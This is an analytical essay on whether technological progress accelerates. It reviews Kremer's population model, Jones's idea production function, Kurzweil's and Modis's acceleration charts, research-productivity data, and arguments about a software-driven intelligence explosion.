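Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians did so without the boomerang, the spear-thrower or stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

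Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is suggestive, but four or five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in much besides size. The model also gets the quantities wrong. When Kremer sets it to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate, which is itself at the low end of the range. It also needs a feedback from population to growth about six times as strong as the one in his worldwide data. He suggests that these mismatches could come from differences in land quality, poor estimates for 10,000 BC, or a model that is too simple. The ranking is much better evidence that larger populations speed up technological progress than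 that growth follows an exact hyperbola.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a historical loop in which more ideas raised output, higher output led people to have more children, and the larger population produced more ideas. He dates the end of this loop to around 1880, when people in the highest-income economies began having fewer children as output rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Since about 1900, output per person in those economies has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year, with no sign of acceleration.

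World population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s because the demographic transition reached different countries at very different times. Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

In a fuller version of Kremer's model, the acceleration itself causes the break. Populations can grow only so fast. While technology improves slowly, population growth keeps pace and income per person barely changes. As technology speeds up, population growth begins to lag and incomes rise. Past a certain income, parents choose smaller families, perhaps because their time has become more valuable or because they want more education for each child. Population growth then slows, so the hyperbolic trend ends while food is still plentiful and long before people run out of room.

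The three engineers had expected a deliberate intervention and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a system of social controls that would hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, but the population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations of earlier decades are still having children.

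### What happens to ideas when population shrinks

Without the link from output to people, research effort still grows if population grows for other reasons, or if a larger share of people do research. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, works out what this means with a more general idea production function, a formula for how research effort L and existing technology produce new technology:

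growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The duplication parameter λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work. The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For technology, A, to keep growing at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, where L is research effort. The long-run growth rate of technology is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, so the number of researchers would have to grow by about 3% a year to sustain 1% annual growth in technology.

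In the long run, research effort can't grow faster than population, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. Better education doesn't remove this limit. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling raise every generation's productivity by the same amount, so researchers become more productive from one generation to the next only if they study for longer.

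Jones nevertheless attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research around the world. All of these have limits, so he thinks growth could slow markedly even if population doesn't shrink.

A shrinking population is much worse in this framework. If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage every year, the total amount of research ever done is finite, and technology approaches a finite limit. Suppose technology is now improving by 1% a year, and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the limit is about 59% above today's level. With a constant number of researchers, technology would reach that level in a century and keep rising, though ever more slowly.

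Jones describes this outcome in *The End of Economic Growth?* as living standards that stagnate for a population that vanishes. Even a society that chooses the best policy can get stuck there if it acts too late. Assuming that the population will shrink is no longer unusual. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, just below the 2.20 needed to keep the world's population stable, but they acknowledge that the difference is within measurement error.

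The number of researchers need not fall when population does. Jones points out that the world has wasted much talent because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. Bringing those people into research could support growth for a long time, but that growth would still depend on adding human effort, and the supply of untapped talent would eventually run out.

### One curve or several steps

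Some forecasters have projected the historical acceleration past the demographic transition by fitting a curve to total economic output instead of population. David Roodman did this in 2020 with estimates of world output from 10,000 BC onwards. A power law fits the estimates well, and if the trend continued, output would become infinite by 2047.

The growth rates behind this fit explain its early date. In the series Roodman used, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500. A hyperbola through the last two points would have reached 30% growth by about 1950, but seventy-five years later the world economy still grows at about 3%. Roodman's curve allows more time because it is also fitted to the other data. It still implies that the twentieth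 century was only a pause in the trend, even though the population feedback behind that trend had already stopped.

Davidson doesn't take the 2047 date literally. He gives more weight to the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years when predicting the near future, because those data are better, and more to the long acceleration when predicting the distant future. He thinks growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he thinks the same of stagnation. In the most thorough survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though nobody had shown them the longer history. His case for growth above 30% depends on machines that could take the place of the missing people in the feedback loop.

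The economist Robin Hanson (2000) reads the same history as a series of exponential phases based on hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is constant within each phase and jumps when a new way of living takes over. In Kremer's figures, the population doubling time was more than 90,000 years before 10,000 BC and averaged about 1,900 years over the next ten thousand years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in 23 years. On this reading, the record doesn't imply a date at which population or output becomes infinite. Another jump may come, but the length of the present phase is little help in predicting when.

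The ancient data probably cannot settle this. DeLong, whose series Hanson used, had no measurements of output for most of history. He calculated earlier incomes from population, because population growth and income per person had moved together between about 1850 and 1950. A test of early world output is therefore largely a second test of early population. The population series also share a source. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that Angus Maddison's series draws heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. That atlas was also Kremer's main source.

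Kremer answered many of these objections. Random errors should make the evidence for his theory look weaker, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. The atlas makers seem to have imagined population rising after a great invention and then levelling off, which isn't his theory. Three other sets of estimates also show growth increasing with population. The earliest figures may be wrong by a large factor, but nobody doubts that growth was tiny then.

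These replies establish that growth accelerated, but not whether it followed a hyperbola or a staircase, because both give tiny growth in the distant past. The only break before modern times that Kremer's tests suggest is at 200 BC, which is also when his figures switch from archaeological evidence to historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly larger exponent, reaching infinity near 2100, also fits the last two thousand years of data reasonably well, so the engineers' margin of five and a half years looks far too narrow.

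Jones's estimate of β gives another reason for caution about the hyperbola. In Kremer's model, a population twice as large goes with technology about 26% better. If β is 3, that improvement makes new ideas twice as hard to find, which cancels the benefit of having twice as many inventors, and growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. An estimate from modern America may not apply to ancient farmers. But the long acceleration could only have happened if ideas got harder to find more slowly than they seem to now, or if people helped one another invent more than they do now.

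### Could technology have accelerated without the people?

The population record alone can't show that people drove the acceleration. In Kremer's simple model, the yearly gain in technology A is g × p × A. Since population p is proportional to A³, this gain is proportional to A⁴, a growth exponent r of 4. Population would follow exactly the same hyperbola in a world where technology improved itself with r = 4, inventors contributed nothing, and population grew only to match the food supply. Acceleration in that world would be self-sustaining, unlike in the real one, where human effort was growing all along.

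Kremer distinguishes the two explanations by looking at the period when population stopped keeping up with technology. If r were 4 even with a fixed population, doubling technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. Income growth rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, and by at most another 1.5 points over the twentieth. He concludes that r is at most 1 with a fixed population. He admits that r might have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but thinks this unlikely, since modern science makes one discovery lead to the next more reliably than tinkering did. A theory based on self-improving technology would also have to explain why Tasmania fell so far behind Eurasia from a similar start.

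This seems to me the strongest evidence in the whole record, and it counts against reading history as a precedent for progress without people.

The long acceleration fails even the weakest test of whether innovation has separated from human effort, which is that technology grows faster than the effort behind it. As long as population rose to absorb every improvement, a 10% gain in technology came with 33% more people, so human effort grew about three times as fast as technology.

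## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the research effort behind its curves

Population growth slowed after the 1960s, but computers kept improving very quickly. Kurzweil sees this as the latest part of a much older pattern, in which technology speeds up because it builds on itself. If that is the whole explanation, computers should show the self-sustaining acceleration that Kremer could not find in the history of population. But Kurzweil's charts leave out how much work went into improving computers, which economists have since tried to measure.

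### Tools, money and new methods

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) starts from the fact that people use each generation of technology to build the next. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalls that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers to work out many of the details of new ones. Innovators also try to improve things by multiples, so a firm that has doubled the speed of a chip will try to double it again. Kurzweil concludes that the speed and cost-effectiveness of a technology rise exponentially.

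Success also attracts more money and effort. Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, which he calls a second level of exponential growth.

Each method, or "paradigm", improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off, so its progress follows an S-curve. When engineers have exhausted one method, they switch to another, and growth continues.

In the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^r, better tools affect r, while more money and researchers affect k. A curve that fits Kurzweil's law doesn't show which of these caused the acceleration, and only better tools could make it self-sustaining.

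Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and calculates that 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. He seems to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade, so the first ten years yield 20 years of progress, the next ten yield 40, and the last five yield another 40. If the rate rises smoothly, the same progress takes about 30 years. For the twenty-first century, he gets about 20,000 years of progress, while smooth growth gives about 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because neither number means much without a way to measure a year of progress.

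### Milestones and memory

Kurzweil measures acceleration partly by the gaps between important events. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots these gaps for a series of events from the origin of life through the first mammals, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and years until the next event on the vertical axis. The events lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration through both biology and technology.

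To answer the objection that he picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He says they show the same trend, so the line doesn't depend on his selection.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected those lists for his own research and sorted their 302 events into 28 clusters. Modis (2012) acknowledges their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted a third online as a class assignment.

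In an afterthought, Modis plays devil's advocate and asks whether there has been any acceleration. People recall fewer events the further back they look, and he thinks this alone could explain the whole pattern. Someone had just told him that his list should include Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years.

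The chart's design makes this problem worse. Life began about four billion years ago, and complex cells followed after about half that time. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before Kurzweil's book, and the web also followed after about half that time. If every gap between events is half the distance to the present, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, whatever the date. A historian who remembered one great event from the past ten years, one from the ninety years before that and one from the nine hundred years before that would get the same straight line in any century.

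Kurzweil's closest reply is his set of fifteen lists, which is a fair answer to the charge that he picked convenient events. The lists don't answer Modis's objection, because people who write at about the same time will forget the past in roughly the same way. A better test would use lists written in 1800 or 1900. If the events on those lists also cluster near the dates they were written, the clustering comes from memory.

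Apart from the afterthought, Modis takes the milestones seriously and argues that the acceleration is about to end. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, shorter gaps mean more change per milestone. An exponential curve and the early part of an S-curve fit the past almost equally well, but they give very different dates for the next five milestones:

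| Milestone | Exponential curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The curve that Modis calls exponential is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite length of time and the curve reaches a singularity at a finite date. On this curve, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite less than a year later.

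In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found no milestones at the dates the exponential curve predicted, which he now gave as 2008, 2015 and 2018. People may reasonably disagree about whether the language models of the 2020s count as a milestone, but the curve predicts one every six days in 2022, and nobody could find that many. The exponential curve has clearly failed, while the S-curve can't be tested until 2033.

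### A century of cheaper computation

Kurzweil's other exhibit, which doesn't depend on what people remember, covers 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. For each, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The earliest are mechanical devices like those that processed the 1890 US census, and later ones use relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits, so Kurzweil treats it as the fifth paradigm of computing rather than the source of the whole trend.

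Even on a logarithmic scale, Kurzweil's line bent upwards:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth rate, compounded continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 to 1950 | 3 years | 23% a year |
| 1950 to 1966 | 2 years | 35% a year |
| Around 2001 | 1 year | 69% a year |

Computers took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000. By 2001, Kurzweil calculated, each day added another million. These measurements of real machines are his best evidence that a technology can speed up for a long time.

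Modis mainly objects to the singularity on the grounds that natural growth never stays exponential. Modis uses the history of American oil production, transistor counts and world population to estimate that growth starts to seriously affect society once it reaches between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. That leaves room for at most a further 14-fold increase, far too little for a singularity.

Kurzweil's irritated reply appears with Modis's chapter. He says that he makes the same point about S-curves in his own book, and that his law concerns the price and capacity of information technology across many such curves. He says it has nothing to do with car accidents or AIDS deaths, which Modis also uses as examples. He sees no slowdown in calculations per second per dollar, and he estimates from the physics of computation that this figure could still improve by a factor of trillions.

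Modis had anticipated part of this answer, arguing that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He is probably right that it eventually levels off, but that doesn't establish where the ceiling is, and his own estimates of ceilings have been unreliable. He expected internet use to stop at 72% of people in the United States and at 33% outside the United States and Europe. More than two-thirds of the world's population is now online.

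Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computation and software a superhuman mind requires, and whether progress will reach that level. A ceiling far above that level would not prevent the singularity he had in mind. Neither an S-curve nor Kurzweil's price chart shows how much research it takes to reach that level.

### Innovations per head, and the brake of complexity

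In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and had declined since.

The number of innovations per year could have doubled even as the rate per person fell by half, because world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Huebner's count may also undercount recent innovations, the opposite of Modis's memory problem, because historians can take decades to recognize that an invention was important.

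John Smart, a futurist who leads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. A modern car contains thousands of improvements that its driver never sees, and a history of technology may not list any of them. This is plausible but hard to test with a list of famous inventions. The hidden improvements should still appear in measurements of economic productivity if they let firms produce more with the same workers and equipment.

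Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that research slows as it goes deeper, an effect they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step, and the more complicated their theories become. They concluded that faster computers would not lead to an understanding of intelligence on any regular schedule.

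Kurzweil replied that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. He argued that the brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times, so researchers don't have to work out every connection separately. But a short description can still be hard to understand. For example, a few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that takes mathematicians decades to explain.

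Critics also said that software wasn't keeping up with hardware. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil answered with an example from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel. In 1988, a standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

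This is good evidence that software can improve as fast as hardware, at least for some problems. It isn't evidence against the complexity brake, which concerns the amount of work behind each improvement, because Kurzweil doesn't report how many people worked on those algorithms in 1988 or 2003.

### Counting the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues supplied that missing number for several technologies. They calculated research productivity, as in the bakery example, and checked whether it fell over time.

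Research requires assistants and equipment as well as researchers, so the four economists measured research effort by dividing each year's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. A firm that spends $10 million on research in a year when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, however it divides the money between people and machines.

Moore's law is the best-known case. From 1971 onwards, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Research effort grew over the same period, first at companies such as Fairchild and Texas Instruments and later at Intel, Samsung and TSMC. By the end of the period, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

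Research productivity in chips therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its original level. If it had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have given 18 times the growth rate, or 630% a year, and chip density would have doubled about every six weeks.

For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors used total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

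They found the same trend almost everywhere else they looked, including yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of individual companies.

Jones notes that studies of single technologies, such as chips and corn, found falling research productivity within each one. This counts against some economists' theory that ideas were no harder to find within any one product line, and that growth was steady only because the economy kept adding product lines and spreading its researchers across them.

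### Is "harder to find" the right description?

Equitable Growth's brief note *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and his co-authors compare the number of researchers with a percentage improvement, and the note asks why a percentage should be the benchmark. If the same two researchers raise a bakery's output by 10 loaves every year, their research productivity falls by this definition, because 10 loaves is a shrinking percentage of the total, even though they add as many loaves as before.

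This objection matters a lot for chips. Twenty doublings over forty years multiply the number of transistors per chip by about a million, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Each researcher was therefore adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors per chip per year at the end as at the beginning, so ideas got far easier to find when measured in transistors. The choice of benchmark matters much less for the economy as a whole, because Jones finds that even equal absolute improvements in productivity have become harder to achieve.

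Percentages are still the right way to measure acceleration, because an intelligence explosion requires shrinking doubling times. But "ideas are getting harder to find" means that a constant number of researchers can't keep up a constant percentage growth rate, not that today's researchers do less or achieve less than earlier ones.

Total factor productivity is also a poor measure of ideas. In Italy and Spain it fell for two decades, which Jones attributes to capital and workers ending up in the wrong firms rather than to a loss of knowledge. In the United States, less discrimination against women and Black Americans raised productivity by putting talent to better use. He guesses that this contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 1.3% annual productivity growth since 1950, but says the number is very uncertain.

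Research effort is hard to measure too. Jones suspects that official figures are too low, since starting a new kind of company should arguably count as research but usually doesn't. It is also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research belongs in a calculation about American growth. Undercounting by the same proportion every year would not change the result, because only the growth of effort matters. But if statisticians missed most of the tinkerers of the 1930s and now record nearly every corporate laboratory, effort has grown by less than 23-fold, and research productivity has fallen by less than the headline figure.

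These problems make the factor of 41 uncertain, but they would have to be very large to eliminate it. The chip result is more certain because engineers can count transistors.

### The steady rate of progress

Jones had proposed a formula for this pattern in 1995, long before he and his co-authors collected these data. It is the idea production function that predicts such bleak results for a shrinking population:

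growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

Earlier models, including the one for which Paul Romer later shared a Nobel Prize, in effect set β to zero, which implies that technology grows faster whenever the number of researchers rises. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers rose a great deal and growth did not speed up, so Jones allowed β to be positive.

Growth is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant. L^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, L, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, A. The two cancel when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so this is technology's long-run growth rate.

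Technological growth tends towards this rate. When growth is faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers can make up for, so growth slows. The reverse happens when growth is slower, and it picks up.

The speed of this adjustment depends mainly on β. Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to move halfway from 2% a year to a steady rate of 1% if β is 3, his estimate for the US economy, and 203 years if β is 0.2, his estimate for chips. A field with a low β can therefore grow faster than its steady rate for generations, so its past growth is a poor guide to the growth its current effort could sustain.

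Multiplying the growth rate by A turns the formula into dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β). If effort is constant, this is the growth equation from earlier, with r = 1 − β. Self-sustaining acceleration requires r above 1, so β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, in percentage terms, as technology advances. Bloom and his co-authors found positive values of β almost everywhere, from about 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

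### Chips with and without new researchers

The chip industry's research effort grew 18-fold in about forty years, or roughly 7% a year, while density grew 35% a year. If the industry was near its steady rate and researchers didn't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), then β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2.

A cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer. Research productivity fell 18-fold while density rose a million-fold, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16. In the American economy, productivity has risen about three- or fourfold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. β is much larger for the economy than for chips because productivity rose far less relative to the fall in research productivity, even though research productivity fell faster per year in chips.

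If researchers did duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and β is lower in the same proportion. Data on steady growth determine only the ratio λ/β, the return to research, which is 5 for chips. With λ at 1, each doubling of the total research ever done on chips leads to five doublings of chip density. For the US economy the return is about one-third, so doubling all past research raises technology by only about 26%.

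Chip technology therefore grew about five times as fast as research effort in percentage terms. This passes the weakest test of whether progress has separated from human effort. The US economy fails that test because its technology grows only about a third as fast as its research effort.

But with β at 0.2, the growth exponent r is 0.8, just below the 1 needed for exponential growth at constant effort. Suppose the industry had hired no additional researchers after 1971 and had kept its equipment budget constant in the same terms. Its growth would have begun at 35% a year and slowed from there:

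| Years | Growth rate at constant effort | Density at constant effort | Density if effort grows 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 15% | 80 | 1,100 |
| 40 | 9% | 790 | 1.2 million |

Density would have risen nearly 800-fold in forty years, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to more than seven, and the final density would have been about 1,500 times lower than it actually was. Moore's law looked like a regular property of the technology because the industry kept adding people and money at a steady rate.

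The estimate also bears on Kurzweil's point about tools, because β already includes the benefit of better ones. Chip designers used ever cheaper computers, and Bloom and his co-authors converted research budgets into researchers at the going wage, without adjusting for the falling price of computing. A laboratory that spent the same share of its budget on computers each year therefore got far more computing for its money, but this didn't raise its measured research effort. Better tools did help, since each researcher could not otherwise have added so many more transistors, but the growing difficulty of the work slightly more than offset that help in percentage terms.

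Maintaining the same pace would have required another 18-fold increase in effort over the following forty years. If the growth of effort fell from 7% to 1% a year, closer to the growth of the world's population, the steady growth rate for chips would fall from 35% to 5%. Growth would take about 13 years to fall halfway to the new rate, according to Jones's formula. During those years the industry could still progress faster than almost any other, even though most of the growth in effort that had sustained it was gone.

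Growing research effort could also explain Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times. If β was 0.2 for computing throughout the twentieth century, a rise in computing's growth rate from 23% to 69% a year would mean that the growth rate of research effort rose from about 5% to 14% a year. This would be Kurzweil's second level of exponential growth, in which a more successful technology attracts more resources. However, the data on chip research start in 1971, too late to cover relays and vacuum tubes, and the price of computation depends on more than chip density. A negative β before 1971 would also have shortened the doubling times, even with a constant number of engineers, and a chart of prices alone can't show which explanation is right.

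## What happens if machines replace human researchers

Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by steadily increasing their research effort. Machine researchers could allow that effort to grow without more hiring, because a company that makes its research software twice as efficient can run twice as many machine researchers on the computers it already owns.

Even if machines do all the research, progress doesn't have to accelerate, as we saw with the imaginary bakery that had no human researchers. It accelerates only if better machines add enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

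### From Good's inference to Chalmers's premise

By I. J. Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. He reasoned that if people could design such a machine, it could design an even better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but not by any particular amount. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 9%, and the one after that is 8.1%, with each gain nine-tenths as large as the one before. Every machine would still produce a better one, as Good expected, but none would be three times as intelligent as the first.

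The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010 with his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can make one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after fifty generations the newest is 117 times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers had in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

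The thesis leaves open how long each design takes. If every generation takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially at 10% a year, which is slower than Moore's law. Doubling times shrink only if later generations come faster. That is a separate assumption, though a plausible one for machines that think faster than their designers.

Chalmers argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. He gave the example of Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Chalmers considered the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person relatively small, but it was enough for Turing to design a computer where an average person would design nothing of importance.

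### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that a single example cannot support a claim about what always happens. Turing also worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that research sometimes yields constant or growing gains early on, but he doubts that such gains continue while machines improve by many orders of magnitude.

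Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, but the example would still fail. Turing's achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average, not slightly above it, and it isn't obvious that the computers he designed could design anything at all.

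Thorstad is right about the example, and he also has more general reasons for doubt. One is that a claim as unusual as sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence. Another is that discoveries get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Thorstad grants that machines are better than people at holding large amounts of knowledge, but replacing human researchers with machines doesn't bring back the easy discoveries that have already been made.

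He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers have applied exponentially growing amounts of computing to chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, but their results have improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

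The problem with the chess and Go results is that they depend on the choice of scale, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly answer that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say which scale they mean and why a gain on it would make a machine a better designer, which neither Good nor Chalmers did.

The main reply to the fishing argument is that economists already allow for it. As Thorstad acknowledges, Davidson's and Roodman's models of explosive growth assume that research productivity falls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes falling research productivity as an apparently severe problem for such forecasts. It also reports a counter-argument from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the economy as a whole can have increasing returns if ideas get harder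 to find slowly enough. On this view, we can't tell whether diminishing returns prevent explosive growth without measuring how strong they are.

Growth can also accelerate without reaching the extreme speed that Thorstad finds implausible. He criticizes, for example, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But with a growth exponent only slightly above 1, growth can accelerate for decades before it looks unusual. Thorstad's case against a sudden explosion doesn't rule out a slow one, because he sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration.

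Bostrom proposed that intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He argued that this difficulty might stay low for a while. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain in software could quickly simplify the copy so that it ran faster, and a program that had learned from a small collection of texts could then learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but says that quick early gains don't show that difficulty stays low for long.

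Bostrom's fraction contains the right quantities, but to get an answer from it we need to know how quickly effort and difficulty each rise as the machines improve.

### When better software speeds up research

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out that AI improving AI is not the only positive feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers worked at Xerox, so the machine slightly sped up the development of better photocopiers, but this feedback died out almost immediately.

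Jones's equation can separate loops that fizzle from loops that accelerate. Ord sets out the usual method, in which the technology level A is the efficiency of research software. If A doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers. Research effort is then

L = C × A

where C is the computing power available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

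and multiplying by A gives

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Acceleration is self-sustaining when r is above 1, or equivalently when λ is greater than β. The return to research, λ/β, is then above 1, which means that doubling all past research more than doubles the software's efficiency.

Doubling efficiency has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It doubles the number of machine researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, a factor of less than 2 if they duplicate some of one another's work. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by 7% when β is 0.5 and falls by 10% when β is 0.75.

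The equation makes the dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad more precise. It includes a version of Chalmers's thesis, since software that is 10% better always supplies 10% more research effort. This doesn't guarantee acceleration, because duplication and growing difficulty can cancel the benefit. But Thorstad's observation that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is above zero, and β must be at least as large as λ to rule out acceleration.

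Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and at first grows by 100% a year, compounded continuously. With λ at 0.6 and computing power constant, β makes a large difference:

| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.1) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 148 | 42 |
| 8 | 9.8 million | 2,981 | 192 |
| 10 | no finite value | 22,026 | 450 |

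The middle column shows exponential growth. After five years, efficiency is growing by 200% a year if β is 0.5 and by 57% a year if β is 0.75.

Progress below the threshold can still be large. With β at 0.75, research slows from the first day, but after five years the same computers do the work of 42 times as many researchers. Chip density took nearly eleven years to increase by that much under Moore's law. Policymakers who learned that λ was slightly below β could rule out a software explosion at constant computing power, but they would still have to prepare for several years of extremely fast change.

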